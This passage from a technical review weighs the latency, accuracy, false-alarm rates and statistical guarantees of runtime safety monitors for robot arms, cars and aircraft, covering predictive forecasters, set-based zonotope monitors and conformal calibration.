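| ReAP, predictor, including the robot's policy | A800 GPU | 81.2 ms | 2.4 m |
| Foresight | H200 GPU | 183.6 ms | 5.5 m |

In Foresight, the image encoder takes 122.5 milliseconds, the predictor 60.2 and the final scoring less than one. Zhang and colleagues consider the total acceptable because one of the policies they tested carries out 16 control steps between plans. But the forecast is ready before the next plan is due only if the robot takes fewer than about 87 control steps a second. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the delay may rule out tasks that need fast reactions.

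Another kind of monitor needs much less computation because it reuses numbers that the robot's policy has already computed, adding less than 0.2 milliseconds. Zhang and colleagues compared monitors of this kind with Foresight on simulated household tasks averaging more than 8,000 steps. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes left alone. Guessing scores 0.5. Foresight scored 0.78, and the best of the lighter monitors scored 0.64. On tasks of about 250 steps, the scores were closer, at 0.94 and 0.88. Foresight's extra computation seems to improve accuracy, and a slow household task leaves enough time for it.

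ReAP takes 81 milliseconds, including 67 for the policy itself. Because the policy has to run anyway, the predictor adds only 14 milliseconds of computation. But the warning still arrives 81 milliseconds after the monitor receives the image, so the time budget has to include all 81. Methods that use the policy to generate several alternative plans and then compare them are slower, and two that Liu and colleagues timed took about 224 milliseconds.

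A slower forecast is worthwhile if it makes the warning earlier by more than the extra computing time. With one simulated policy, ReAP's detector alone raised its first alarm 45% of the way through a failed run on average, counting missed failures as 100%. Adding the predictor reduced this to 33%, a gain far larger than the 14 milliseconds of extra computing time. Balanced accuracy also rose slightly, so the monitor was not simply raising more alarms of every kind. In the Uber crash, poor path prediction caused a delay of several seconds that faster computation could not have prevented.

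Liu and colleagues also ran ReAP on a real robot, but they recorded the alarms without letting them change the robot's movements. The test therefore doesn't show whether the alarms left enough time to recover.

#### What carries over to vehicles

Foresight spends almost all its running time turning images into a prediction and almost none evaluating the result, and a camera-based monitor for a car would probably do the same. The monitor could save time by sharing the image encoder of the car's driving software, but then an encoder error that hid a pedestrian from the driving software would also hide the pedestrian from the monitor.

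The measured times do not apply to a vehicle's computer, which has much tighter limits on power and cooling than data-centre chips like the H200 and A800. Zhang and colleagues also averaged 100 runs after 10 warm-up runs, and the times varied by about 0.1 milliseconds or less, which suggests that the GPU was running little else. Engineers could shrink the models to fit a vehicle's computer, but would then have to measure the accuracy again.

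Robot arms can also tolerate more delay. An arm moving at 0.2 metres per second travels less than 4 centimetres during a Foresight forecast, and it can often stop until the forecast is ready. A car on a motorway travels 5.5 metres in the same time and cannot safely stop to wait, and a fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in flight.

### Forecasting a safety margin

A monitor that forecasts a single number from past measurements needs far less computation than one that works from images. Sharifi and colleagues compared four neural forecasters of this kind on their simulated taxiing aircraft and a simulated car that steers by camera. Three of them, TFT, MQCNN and Seq2Seq, produce the whole forecast at once. The fourth, DeepAR, predicts one step at a time and uses each prediction as input for the next, so its errors can accumulate and its computing time grows with the forecast horizon.

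In the table, the first figure in each pair is the share of breaches the forecaster predicted, and the second is the share of its warnings that were correct. All the figures are for a 3-second horizon and the most cautious setting, in which the monitor warns if there is even a 0.5% chance of a breach.

| Forecaster | Aircraft: distance from centreline | Aircraft: heading | Car: distance from lane centre |
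|---|---|---|---|
| TFT | 100.0% / 92.4% | 93.2% / 30.8% | 98.5% / 60.5% |
| MQCNN | 97.9% / 95.6% | 73.8% / 24.9% | 98.5% / 46.0% |
| Seq2Seq | 96.6% / 96.7% | 56.4% / 26.1% | 95.5% / 50.5% |
| DeepAR | 100.0% / 71.2% | 74.6% / 11.8% | 91.1% / 61.0% |

TFT was the best choice overall. Its 100.0% is rounded, since it missed about 17 of roughly 49,000 breaches. The results for heading were worse partly because breaches of that limit were rarer. The driving results come from only 175 short recordings.

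TFT, MQCNN and Seq2Seq took about 2 milliseconds per forecast at every horizon. DeepAR reached 10 milliseconds with a 12-second horizon and 36 seconds of past data, and took much longer with more past data. But it was the most accurate of the four at 12 seconds, so a designer who wanted that horizon would have to choose between accuracy and speed.

Sharifi and colleagues argue that the monitor's average latency must be shorter than the controller's cycle, so that a warning arrives before the next command. For comparison, they cite a 10-millisecond limit for planning and control in an autonomous racing series, and cycles of 12 to 16 milliseconds in vision systems for drones and other aircraft. The criterion is reasonable, but it should apply to worst-case latency instead of the average.

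In the experiments by Sharifi and colleagues, the difference between 2 and 10 milliseconds hardly matters, because the data contain only one reading per second. A breach that starts to develop just after a reading would go undetected for almost a second, regardless of the forecaster. The 3-second horizon is also tight. They chose it because a person needs at least 3 seconds to take over a vehicle travelling at 30 mph, but this leaves no time for the recovery itself. An automatic fallback could use nearly all of the 3 seconds.

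Memory is less of a constraint. TFT, the largest of the four forecasters, occupied about 175 megabytes and used at most 700 while running, which is 17.5% of the memory of NVIDIA's least powerful embedded GPU. However, the forecasters ran on a V100, a data-centre GPU, so they would probably take longer than 2 milliseconds on the embedded one.

### Isolating the monitor

Even a fast monitor can be late if it shares a computer with a neural network that uses up the memory or processor time. A second computer would avoid this but add weight and power consumption. Nesti and colleagues instead divided one chip into two parts using a hypervisor, a layer of software beneath the operating systems that controls which of them can use each processor core, device and area of memory.

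In the pendulum experiment, a hypervisor split the computer into two parts. One part ran Linux and the neural controller on three cores. The other ran the monitor and the backup controller on the fourth, under a small operating system built for predictable timing. The hypervisor also divided the cache, the fast memory that the cores share, and reserved memory bandwidth for each part. Without such measures, a busy neural network can slow down a program on another core even if the two never exchange data.

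The pendulum's control loop ran every 4 milliseconds and its monitor every 2. Over 10,000 samples, the round trip to the neural network took between 0.29 and 3.98 milliseconds, so the slowest answer arrived less than 0.03 milliseconds before the 4-millisecond limit. The monitor took less than half a microsecond to calculate whether the backup controller could still recover the pendulum.

Each time it runs, the monitor also checks whether the network has delivered a new command. If not, the network has missed its deadline and the backup controller can take over. The monitor never has to wait for the network, so a delay in the Linux part cannot delay the monitor.

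The rover had a much looser deadline of 100 milliseconds, set by a laser scanner that delivered ten scans a second. When the team threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor triggered a stop within one scan period. At the network's normal top speed of 1 metre per second, the rover would have moved at most 10 centimetres in that time. On the rover, both halves of the chip ran Linux, and the evidence that the protected half met its deadline is 3,000 measurements rather than a proof.

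Nesti and colleagues note that the pendulum's monitor should test the state predicted for the next step, because one bad command could carry the pendulum beyond recovery before the monitor runs again. They left this prediction out, partly because of strict timing and limited computing resources. They relied instead on a cautious estimate of the region from which the pendulum can recover, and did not see the problem in their experiments.

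Unlike the monitors in these experiments, a large learned predictor would probably need a GPU and complex software of the kind that Nesti and colleagues put in the untrusted half. The protected half could then detect a late forecast and start the backup manoeuvre, but it could not make the forecast arrive on time. The team plans to try running networks on programmable circuits (FPGAs) instead of GPUs, and says larger models will need a full timing analysis.

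## How accurate must a prediction be, and which errors matter most?

A car travelling at 30 metres per second can stop in 64 metres if it brakes at 7 metres per second squared, but needs 90 metres on a wet road that allows only 5. If the monitor's forecast uses 7 on the wet road, the car starts braking 64 metres from an obstacle and, even with no delay, hits it at 16 metres per second (58 km/h). Using 5 on a road that allows 7 is an error of the same size, but it only makes the car brake 26 metres early, less than a second too soon. Neither error has any effect when there is no obstacle ahead.

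### Errors that change the decision

Let $h$ be the true safety margin, which is negative if the backup manoeuvre would fail, and let $\hat h$ be the monitor's estimate of it. If the monitor acts when $\hat h$ is negative, an error matters only when it puts the estimate on the wrong side of zero:

$$\text{missed alarm: } h < 0 \le \hat h, \qquad \text{false alarm: } \hat h < 0 \le h$$

A prediction error of 10 metres can change the decision when the car has 5 metres to spare, but not when it has 50. Most driving leaves a wide margin, so the average error over all driving mostly measures errors that don't affect the decision.

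Ranking forecasters by average error can also put the less safe one first. Suppose one forecaster always underestimates the margin by 1 metre, while another is exact 99 times out of 100 and overestimates it by 25 metres the other time. The second has the smaller average error, 0.25 metres against 1 metre, but it is the one that can miss a danger.

Benchmarks for forecasting road users usually rank models by displacement error, the distance between predicted and actual positions. Many score only the most accurate of six predicted paths, so a model can do well without identifying which of the six is likely. In *Closing the Loop*, Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025) tested whether a better score leads to better driving. They connected six learned forecasters to two path planners and ran each pair through 50 simulated scenes based on real drives, such as merges and pedestrian crossings.

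With the more sophisticated planner, which prepares for several possible futures, the car drove best using the forecaster that ranked fifth of the six on accuracy. It collided in one scene with that forecaster and in three with the most accurate one. These numbers are too small to rank the two forecasters, but they are no evidence that the extra accuracy made the car safer. The choice of planner seems to have mattered more. With a simpler planner that considers only the most likely path, the car collided in six scenes even when it was given the exact future movements of everyone else. Some of those collisions may be artificial, because the other road users followed recorded movements and could not react to the car.

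The forecasters were also least accurate in the scenes where errors mattered most. The best one's average error rose from 0.57 metres on a broad set of recordings to 0.87 metres in these 50 scenes, which Bouzidi and colleagues chose because the car and another road user were heading for the same spot at nearly the same time.

Distance from a human driver's path is an equally poor guide to whether a plan is safe. *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) examined plans by VaVAM, a learned driving model, in a simulator. Plans from runs that ended in a collision were a median of 1.2 metres from the human path, compared with 2.0 metres for plans from completed runs. A failure criterion like the 2-metre deviation that Advani and colleagues used could therefore pass many dangerous plans.

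Displacement error is still useful for some purposes. *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?* (2026) found that it correlates with hazards among plans from a single planner, but much less across different planners. Errors over five seconds correlated with hazards better than errors over three, because many mistakes become visible only once the car has committed to a lane or entered a junction. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) argues that simple error measures are often sufficient where road users interact little, such as on highways. Using these measures to compare forecasters there seems reasonable, but a monitor also has to work in difficult scenes.

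The forecast also has to be right early enough for the response to work. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) studied this with simulated robot arms by restoring failed runs to saved moments and retrying from there. One robot policy failed 66 times on a set of altered tasks. By a cautious estimate, only 14 of those failures contained a moment from which carrying on had at least an even chance of success. Allowing a scripted recovery movement as well raised this to 34. Even with a perfectly accurate alarm, there would have been no good way to rescue the other 32.

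### How error grows with the horizon

The simplest forecast assumes that a vehicle keeps its present velocity. If it actually accelerates, brakes or turns at a rate $a$, the predicted position after $t$ seconds is wrong by

$$\tfrac{1}{2}at^2$$

A constant acceleration error of 7 metres per second squared causes a position error that grows with the square of the lead time, reaching 3.5 metres after one second, 14 after two and 31.5 after three.

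Henzinger, Kresse and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Monitoring of Black-Box Dynamical Systems*, reduce this error by estimating acceleration from recent positions. Their monitor needs no model of the machine or its controller. It reads the position every $\tau$ seconds and divides the change since the last reading by $\tau$ to estimate the velocity. The change in estimated velocity, divided by $\tau$ again, gives the acceleration. The monitor can continue in this way to higher derivatives, and it then extrapolates with a Taylor polynomial. With degree 2, the forecast for $m$ steps ahead is

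$$\hat x(t+m\tau) = x_0 + m\tau\,\nabla x_0 + \frac{(m\tau)^2}{2}\,\nabla^2 x_0$$

where $x_0$ is the latest position, $\nabla x_0$ the estimated velocity and $\nabla^2 x_0$ the estimated acceleration. Degree 1 leaves out the last term, which gives the constant-velocity forecast behind time to collision. Henzinger and colleagues call the estimation step "learning", but it uses only the last few readings and no training data, so it is much closer to curve fitting than to a neural forecaster.

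#### The error bound

For a polynomial of degree $\ell$, the forecast error is at most

$$\frac{B_{\ell+1}}{(\ell+1)!}(m\tau)^{\ell+1} \;+\; \tau\sum_{p=1}^{\ell}\frac{p}{2}\,B_{p+1}\,\frac{(m\tau)^p}{p!} \;+\; O(\tau^2)$$

$B_p$ is the largest magnitude of the $p$-th derivative of position during the forecast. $B_2$ is the largest acceleration, and $B_3$ is the largest jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes).

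- The first term is the error from stopping at degree $\ell$. It grows with a power of the horizon, so it dominates long forecasts. For degree 1, it is the 3.5 and 14 metres above.
- The second term arises because the monitor estimates derivatives from past readings, which lag slightly behind the present. More frequent readings shrink it.
- The last term collects smaller errors that shrink with the square of the time between readings.

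In the published version, $p/2$ appears as a longer sum and the second term lacks the factor $(m\tau)^p/p!$. For horizons up to one second, the omission only loosens the bound, but for longer horizons it can make the bound too small.

If a car has been braking steadily at 7 metres per second squared and the monitor reads its position every 0.01 seconds, the constant-velocity forecast is wrong by about 3.5 metres after one second, and the degree-2 forecast by 3.5 centimetres. But if the driver first touches the brake just after the latest reading, the past positions do not reflect the braking, and both forecasts are wrong by metres.

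The bound accounts for this case through the jerk. If braking builds from zero to 7 metres per second squared in 0.3 seconds, the jerk is about 23 metres per second cubed. The first term for degree 2 is then 3.9 metres after one second and 31 metres after two, which is more than the 14 metres for constant velocity. The real error would be smaller because the jerk lasts only 0.3 seconds, but the bound must hold even if the jerk continues.

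The monitor also cannot measure $B_2$ or $B_3$, because they describe motion that has not happened yet. Tyre grip limits a car's acceleration, but a limit on how suddenly another driver will brake is harder to justify.

The bound also assumes exact readings, but real measurements are noisy. Estimating acceleration involves dividing by $\tau^2$, so with readings every 0.01 seconds, position errors of 1 centimetre could distort the estimate by up to 400 metres per second squared. A practical version would have to smooth the readings first, which adds delay.

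#### Racing cars and an F-16

Henzinger and colleagues compared their monitor with time to collision on a simulated one-tenth-scale racing car, which had to stay at least 0.5 metres from the edge of the track. Some of its controllers followed a planned path, while others steered towards the most open space. Each pair of figures in the table gives the share of dangerous time steps the monitor missed, followed by the share of safe steps at which it raised a false alarm.

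| Controller and horizon | Taylor monitor | Time to collision |
|---|---|---|
| Planned path, 0.5 s | 0.1% / 1.4% | 4.6% / 4.2% |
| Planned path, 1 s | 0.9% / 9.9% | 13.0% / 23.6% |
| Open space, 0.5 s | 0.7% / 5.4% | 19.2% / 1.8% |
| Open space, 1 s | 0.3% / 26.2% | 8.9% / 19.8% |

The Taylor monitor missed far fewer dangers in every row. But doubling the horizon multiplied its false alarms by seven on the planned path and by five in open space. With a one-second horizon, about half of its warnings on the planned path and nearly two thirds of those in open space were false.

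The open-space controllers steered less smoothly, which made the higher derivatives less useful. For these controllers, the constant-velocity forecast was slightly more accurate than the degree-2 forecast at horizons beyond about 0.8 seconds.

In the second simulation, a simplified F-16 had to stay between 1,000 and 45,000 feet, and the monitors predicted about 1.65 seconds ahead. Neither monitor missed a danger. Over 33.75 million steps, the Taylor monitor raised 20,309 false alarms and the time-to-collision monitor raised 298,477. The published error rates do not match these counts, so the size of the advantage is uncertain, but every reported measure that differs between the two favours the Taylor monitor. A smoothly flying aircraft is close to the best case for the Taylor monitor.

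### False alarms per hour

These results count every time step separately, but a driver would notice how many false alarms occur in an hour. Suppose a monitor checks ten times a second, and each check in a safe situation has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a false alarm. That would be an excellent result in the table above, but an hour contains 36,000 checks, so the monitor would average 3.6 false alarms an hour. To reduce this to one false alarm per 1,000 hours of driving, the chance per check would have to be about 1 in 36 million.

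Errors in successive checks are correlated, because a shadow or metal sign that causes one false check will probably cause another a tenth of a second later. This groups the false checks together without changing their average of 3.6 an hour. If each group lasts two seconds, or 20 checks, the driver gets 0.18 false alarms an hour, or about one every five and a half hours.

Requiring two alarms in a row is also less useful when false alarms are correlated. If checks were independent, this rule would reduce the 3.6 false alarms an hour to about one in 2,800 hours. But if a false alarm has a 95% chance of continuing at the next check, false alarms come in groups of 20 on average, and the rule removes only one group in twenty. Designers therefore need to measure how long false alarms last as well as how often they occur.

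Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, limit the chance of a false alarm over a whole episode, however strongly its checks depend on one another. Their monitor checks a learned barrier certificate, a function $B(x)$ that gives every state a risk score. If the certificate is valid, the score should not rise on average from one step to the next. The monitor keeps a running measure of the evidence against this, starting at $M_0 = 1$:

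$$M_{t+1} = M_t\,\big(1 + \lambda_t\,[B(x_{t+1}) - B(x_t)]\big)$$

The monitor sets the weight $\lambda_t$ before receiving the next state and keeps $\lambda_t$ small enough that $M$ never becomes negative. As long as the certificate is valid, $M$ does not grow on average, and the probability that $M$ ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the monitor raises an alarm when $M$ reaches 100, and at most 1% of episodes have a false alarm.

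An episode in the default setting has 400 steps. At ten steps a second, it would last 40 seconds, so an hour would contain 90 episodes. Even a 1% false-alarm rate per episode would therefore allow up to 0.9 false alarms an hour. Limiting them to one in 1,000 hours would require raising the threshold from 100 to 90,000, which would also delay real alarms.

Cao and colleagues also let designers vary the threshold during the episode. Their default starts it about 55 times higher and lowers it gradually, so that brief disturbances early on do not trigger an alarm. Starting low gives earlier alarms, but the original limit on false alarms no longer holds. An alarm means that the observed motion no longer fits the certificate, not that a crash is predicted. A vehicle could head for danger without triggering the monitor if its motion still fitted the certificate.

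### Choosing the margin

Monitors usually guard against forecast error with a buffer like the one in ground collision systems, acting before the estimated distance to spare reaches zero. Suppose the errors in that estimate are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 metres. The table shows how the buffer affects two approaches to an obstacle, one in which the car must brake now and one in which it still has 10 metres to spare.

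| Buffer | Chance of missing the first | Chance of a false alarm in the second |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 50% | 2.3% |
| 5 m | 16% | 16% |
| 10 m | 2.3% | 50% |
| 15 m | 0.1% | 84% |

A larger buffer reduces one error but increases the other, while a better forecast reduces both. If the standard deviation were 2.5 metres, a 5-metre buffer would bring both error rates down to 2.3%. A constant error is much easier to handle than one that changes unpredictably from moment to moment, because engineers can subtract a known bias of, say, 10 metres.

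The right balance depends on how rare real danger is and what each error costs. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues derive the highest false-alarm rate at which a monitor is still better than none. In simplified notation, it is

$$f^* = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{d\,S}{F}$$

Here $p$ is the share of runs that would fail without intervention, $d$ the share of those failures that the monitor catches, $S$ the average saving from catching one, and $F$ the loss from a false alarm. For the robot arms, catching a failure saves the time the arm would have spent on a hopeless attempt, and a false alarm adds the time for a reset and another attempt. Even an ideal detector that recognised every failure immediately would save time overall only if it raised false alarms in no more than 2.0% to 3.3% of successful runs. One real monitor, tuned for a false-alarm rate of 5%, made the average task take longer than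 it would have with no monitor.

Errors have very different consequences for a car and a rocket. Suppose 1 in 100,000 close approaches between cars would end in a crash, and a crash is 1,000 times as bad as needless braking. A detector that caught every impending crash could then raise false alarms in about 1% of the safe approaches before the needless braking did more harm than the crashes it prevented. If crashes were ten times rarer, that limit would fall to 0.1%. For a rocket, the harm from a false alarm, $F$, includes the loss of the vehicle and its payload, since nobody can reverse a termination.

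False braking occurs in service, but its frequency is hard to establish. Topalidou (2026), in *Drivers in France take legal action over ‘phantom braking’*, reports that eleven drivers filed a complaint alleging that cars with automatic emergency braking had stopped suddenly without warning. France's transport ministry is investigating possible software or sensor faults. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports that NHTSA ended its Tesla investigation because the demonstrated hazard was low.

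Most needless braking ends without a collision, so a low hazard does not imply a low rate of false alarms. False alarms are also hard to count because, as Gao and colleagues point out, an alarm is not necessarily false when the failure never happens. The intervention may have prevented it. Running the monitor silently, without letting it brake, rules out that explanation, but the driver may still prevent the crash.

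### Monitors that never miss

A set-based monitor checks every state that its measurements and assumptions allow, and raises an alarm if any is unsafe. It misses no unsafe state as long as the assumptions hold. However, a car 1.5 metres away in the next lane could swerve at 7 metres per second squared and make contact in 0.65 seconds, so a monitor that allowed for every such swerve over the next two seconds would brake whenever another car drove alongside.

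These false alarms come from assuming too little about other drivers, but others come from the monitor's arithmetic. To keep the computation manageable, a monitor over-approximates, replacing the exact set of possible states with a larger, simpler set that contains it. *Cutting Corners on Uncertainty* (Finkbeiner, Fränzle and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a quantity between 2 and 6 is subtracted from itself. The result must be 0, but ordinary interval arithmetic gives a range from −4 to 4 because it treats the two copies as unrelated.

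Such errors build up over time. In one of their examples, a factory robot must stay out of part of a building and estimates its position from noisy acceleration measurements. Each new position estimate contains the errors of all the earlier ones. If the monitor treats these shared errors as separate, the range of possible positions widens too quickly and eventually overlaps the forbidden area, even if the robot is nowhere near it. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes the same problem in monitors that predict sets of future states, where the accumulated error makes the backup controller take over too early.

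The remedy is to track which errors are shared. If a position is $4 + 2\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is an unknown number between −1 and 1, subtracting it from itself gives 0, as it should. The set of states described this way is a zonotope, a symmetrical shape with flat sides. Every measurement adds another unknown, so the monitor must regularly replace the zonotope with a simpler one that encloses it to avoid running out of memory and time. *Stream-based Online and Offline Monitoring under Measurement Noise* (2026) found that more precise monitoring took longer to compute.

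In *Predictive Zonotope Reduction*, Krsmanović, Kohn and colleagues reduced the resulting false alarms by changing how the monitor simplifies the shape. Each time, the new monitor uses whichever of four existing methods it estimates will keep the shape tightest over the next five readings, whereas engineers normally use one method throughout. Because this search is slow, the team also trained small neural networks to imitate its choices. They tested the monitors on a simulated five-joint robot arm, checking ten times a second whether it had entered a forbidden region.

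| How the monitor chooses a method | False alarms per safe check |
|---|---|
| Best single method throughout | 29.68% |
| Best method for the current step only | 1.96% |
| Search over the next five readings | 1.78% |
| One neural network | 5.08% |
| Three networks voting | 1.92% |
| Three networks, with a search when they disagree | 1.79% |

Switching between methods produced most of the improvement, and looking further ahead added little. None of the monitors missed a violation in about 700,000 checks.

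The neural networks are the only learned part, and they can choose only among methods that always enclose the true set. This is a sensible place to use a learned component, because a bad choice makes the shape larger and causes more false alarms but cannot cause a missed alarm. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* describes a similar division in its set-based design, where better measurements let the monitor approve more commands but do not change how safe the approved commands are.

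The guarantee still depends on the assumed limits on sensor error. If a sensor is wrong by more than its limit, the true state may lie outside the zonotope, and the monitor can miss a violation.

The remaining false alarms are also too frequent for many uses. At ten checks a second, a rate of 1.78% means about 640 checks an hour raise a false alarm, compared with more than 10,000 for the best single method. The number depends on how often the arm works near the forbidden region, and the false alarms probably come in groups, so there would be far fewer separate interruptions. The rates also appear to be measured against the same monitor without any simplification. If so, they leave out false alarms that sensor noise would cause.

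## What guarantees can calibration give, and when do they fail?

A set-based monitor misses no safety violations as long as its sensor errors stay within known limits. A neural network that forecasts a path has no known error limit, but engineers can measure its errors on past runs and use them to set the monitor's margin. Conformal prediction sets this margin in a way that bounds how often it will be too small. The bound holds for any predictor, even a poor one, if the past runs are representative of the next one.

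### The ranking argument

Suppose engineers record 99 emergency stops and note how many metres the forecast overestimated the space left at the end of each. If nothing sets the next stop apart from these, its error is equally likely to take any rank among all 100 errors. It exceeds the 95th smallest of the old errors only if it is one of the five largest of the 100, so a buffer of that size will be too small in 5% of stops.

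In general, let $s_1, \dots, s_N$ be the scores from the calibration runs, $s_{(k)}$ the $k$-th smallest of them, and $s_{N+1}$ the score of the next run. Then

$$P\big(s_{N+1} \le s_{(k)}\big) \ge \frac{k}{N+1}$$

with equality if no two scores are the same. To keep the failure rate at or below $\varepsilon$, engineers choose $k = \lceil (N+1)(1-\varepsilon) \rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up. The argument uses only the order of the scores, so it needs no assumption about how the errors are distributed. A bad forecaster simply gets a large margin.

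The guarantee assumes only that the $N+1$ scores are exchangeable. *Learning-Based Approaches to Predictive Monitoring with Conformal Statistical Guarantees* (Cairoli, Bortolussi and Paoletti, 2023), a tutorial on neural networks that approximate reachability analysis, defines this as every ordering of the values being equally likely. Independent runs under the same conditions are exchangeable, but successive moments of one drive generally are not, because errors persist from one moment to the next and a wet road affects all of them. Researchers therefore often treat a whole run as one example, so an hour of driving at ten forecasts a second may count as a single calibration run even though it produces 36,000 errors.

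The formula also limits how low the failure rate can go. The rank $k$ cannot exceed $N$, because there is no larger calibration score to use as the threshold, and this requires

$$N + 1 \ge \frac{1}{\varepsilon}$$

With 50 runs, the lowest error rate that calibration can guarantee is 1 in 51, or about 2%, because the next run has a 1 in 51 chance of being worse than all 50. Ranking the runs doesn't show how much worse it could be.

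| Target failure rate | Examples needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9 |
| 2% | 49 |
| 0.1% | 999 |
| 1 in a billion | 999,999,999 |

Engineers can claim a lower rate from fewer examples only by assuming something about the errors they have not seen, such as that those errors follow a bell curve. That assumption would be hard to defend for a neural network in an unusual situation.

### A monitor for test pilots

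Test pilots fly aggressive manoeuvres to measure aircraft behaviour that engineers know only roughly, so they need a clear rule for when to abort. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (Feldman, Harp and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple monitor built for this purpose and tested in simulation.

The simulated manoeuvre is a rudder doublet, in which the pilot commands rudder one way for a second, then the other way for a second. A run becomes unsafe if the sideways acceleration reaches 0.5 g. The aircraft model came from the US Air Force's test pilot school, and Feldman and colleagues varied its parameters at random within a known range. They ran simulations until they had 50 unsafe runs, and kept the safe runs as well.

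The monitor's forecast is linear. Every 0.05 seconds it receives six quantities, including the sideslip angle, the roll and yaw rates and the sideways acceleration. It joins the last three readings into a list of 18 numbers, $o_t$, and predicts the six quantities 0.25 seconds ahead:

$$\hat y = M o_t + \mu$$

Feldman and colleagues fitted $M$ and $\mu$ to the safe runs by least squares. This is the learned predictor in the system.

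Next, the monitor compares the forecast with examples. For each unsafe run, the team went back to 0.25 seconds before the limit was broken and stored the forecast made at that moment. These 50 forecasts form the unsafe set $U$. The safe set $S$ holds forecasts from 50 moments in each safe run. The score of a new forecast is

$$s(\hat y) = \min_{u \in U} \lVert \hat y - u \rVert^2 - \min_{v \in S} \lVert \hat y - v \rVert^2$$

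which is negative when the nearest unsafe example is closer than the nearest safe one.

To set the threshold, the team scored each unsafe example against the other 49 and the safe set, then sorted the 50 scores. For a target miss rate of 10%, $k$ is $51 \times 0.9$ rounded up, or 46, so the monitor warns whenever a new score is at or below the 46th smallest. For 2%, the threshold is the largest of the 50 scores.

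The same 50 examples can be used for both comparison and calibration because a new unsafe run is scored the same way as the old ones, against all the others. Adding the new run to the set could lower the old examples' scores, by giving them a closer unsafe neighbour, but could never raise them. The threshold computed without it is therefore at least as high as the ranking argument requires, and a higher threshold means more warnings.

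The pilot sees a number between 0 and 1, the smallest target miss rate at which the monitor would not raise an alert. A value of 0.5 means that the forecast looks more dangerous than about half of the unsafe examples did 0.25 seconds before failure. The number is easy to misread as the chance of breaking the limit, which also depends on how common unsafe runs are.

#### Comparison with simpler scores

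Feldman and colleagues built the monitor ten times, each time from a different set of 50 unsafe runs, and tested it on 500 runs. The measured miss rate stayed below the target. They then calibrated four alternatives in the same way:

- the nearest-neighbour score on the 18 recent readings, with no forecast
- the nearest-neighbour score after a standard method had compressed the 18 readings to six numbers
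- the current sideways acceleration
- the sideways acceleration forecast for 0.25 seconds ahead

Because calibration controls the misses of every version, the versions differ mainly in how often they raise an alarm during a safe run. The full monitor did better than the first three alternatives, but the forecast acceleration did better still. (Its miss rate slightly exceeded the target, which the team attributes to averaging over only ten sets.)

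When engineers can write down the limit and measure the quantity it applies to, the sensible choice is to forecast that quantity and calibrate a threshold on it. The nearest-neighbour score is meant for limits that people can check only afterwards, such as those that require a structural analysis too slow to run in flight. Feldman and colleagues have not yet tested it on such a limit. Forecasting clearly helped, since predicted acceleration gave a better alarm than current acceleration.

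The test was easy for a linear forecast because the simulated aircraft was also linear. The warning also comes only 0.25 seconds ahead. A person needs roughly that long just to begin responding to a signal, so a pilot would probably abort too late. An automatic abort could make better use of the warning. A longer horizon would give the pilot more time but make the forecast less accurate.

### Misses, false alarms and averages

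The flight-test bound guarantees a timely warning in at least a fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of the runs that become unsafe. It does not limit false alarms, so a monitor that warned all the time would satisfy it.

*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) describes a failure detector for robots whose threshold is calibrated on a set of successful runs. At most a chosen share of new successful runs will then trigger false alarms, but the detector could miss every failure without violating that limit.

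The false-alarm bound is much easier to obtain, because successful runs are plentiful. A fleet of cars could record 99,999 uneventful trips and calibrate for a false alarm in at most one trip in 100,000. Recording 99,999 impending crashes would be far harder. A designer who needs both bounds also needs a score that separates safe runs from unsafe ones, since calibration only moves the threshold. If the scores of safe and unsafe runs overlap, the two bounds will require different thresholds.

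Both bounds are averages over the kinds of run in the calibration data. Suppose 95% of unsafe runs are of a familiar type, and the monitor catches them all. In the other 5%, the aircraft responds unusually, and the monitor misses 40% of these runs. The overall miss rate is 2%, as guaranteed, but a pilot whose aircraft responds unusually faces a miss rate of 40%.

The bounds also hold only on average over possible calibration samples. If engineers set a threshold at the highest of 50 independent scores, intending to miss no more than 2% of unsafe runs, the chance that their monitor misses more than 5% is $0.95^{50}$, or about 8%. To be 95% confident that their particular monitor misses no more than 2%, they would need 149 unsafe runs instead of the 49 that are enough for the average guarantee. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses this stricter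 kind of guarantee, with a separate allowance for an unlucky calibration set. It requires the scores to be independent and identically distributed, a stronger condition than exchangeability.

### The one-in-a-billion target

Aviation aims for much lower failure rates than 2%. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the objective is less than one accident per 10 million hours for all of an aircraft's systems together. If a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, the usual limit for each is therefore one occurrence per billion hours. The federation says the European aviation regulator plans to apply the same limit to electric vertical take-off aircraft that carry passengers over congested areas.

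This is a rate per hour, while a miss rate is a share of hazards, so comparing them requires knowing how often the hazard occurs. If a hazard arises once per 100,000 flight hours and the monitor misses 2% of them, the rate of missed hazards is

$$\frac{1}{100{,}000} \times 0.02 = 2 \times 10^{-7} \text{ per hour}$$

or 2 per 10 million hours. If each missed hazard caused a fatal accident, this one hazard would use up twice the allowance for the whole aircraft, and 200 times its own share.

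If a hazard arises once per 100,000 flight hours, the monitor could miss at most one in 10,000 to meet the target of one missed hazard per billion hours. Calibrating it to that rate takes 9,999 unsafe examples. If they have to come from service, collecting them would take about a billion flight hours. Examples of a rarer hazard would take just as long to collect. If the hazard arose once per million hours, the monitor would need only 999 examples, but each would take ten times as long to turn up.

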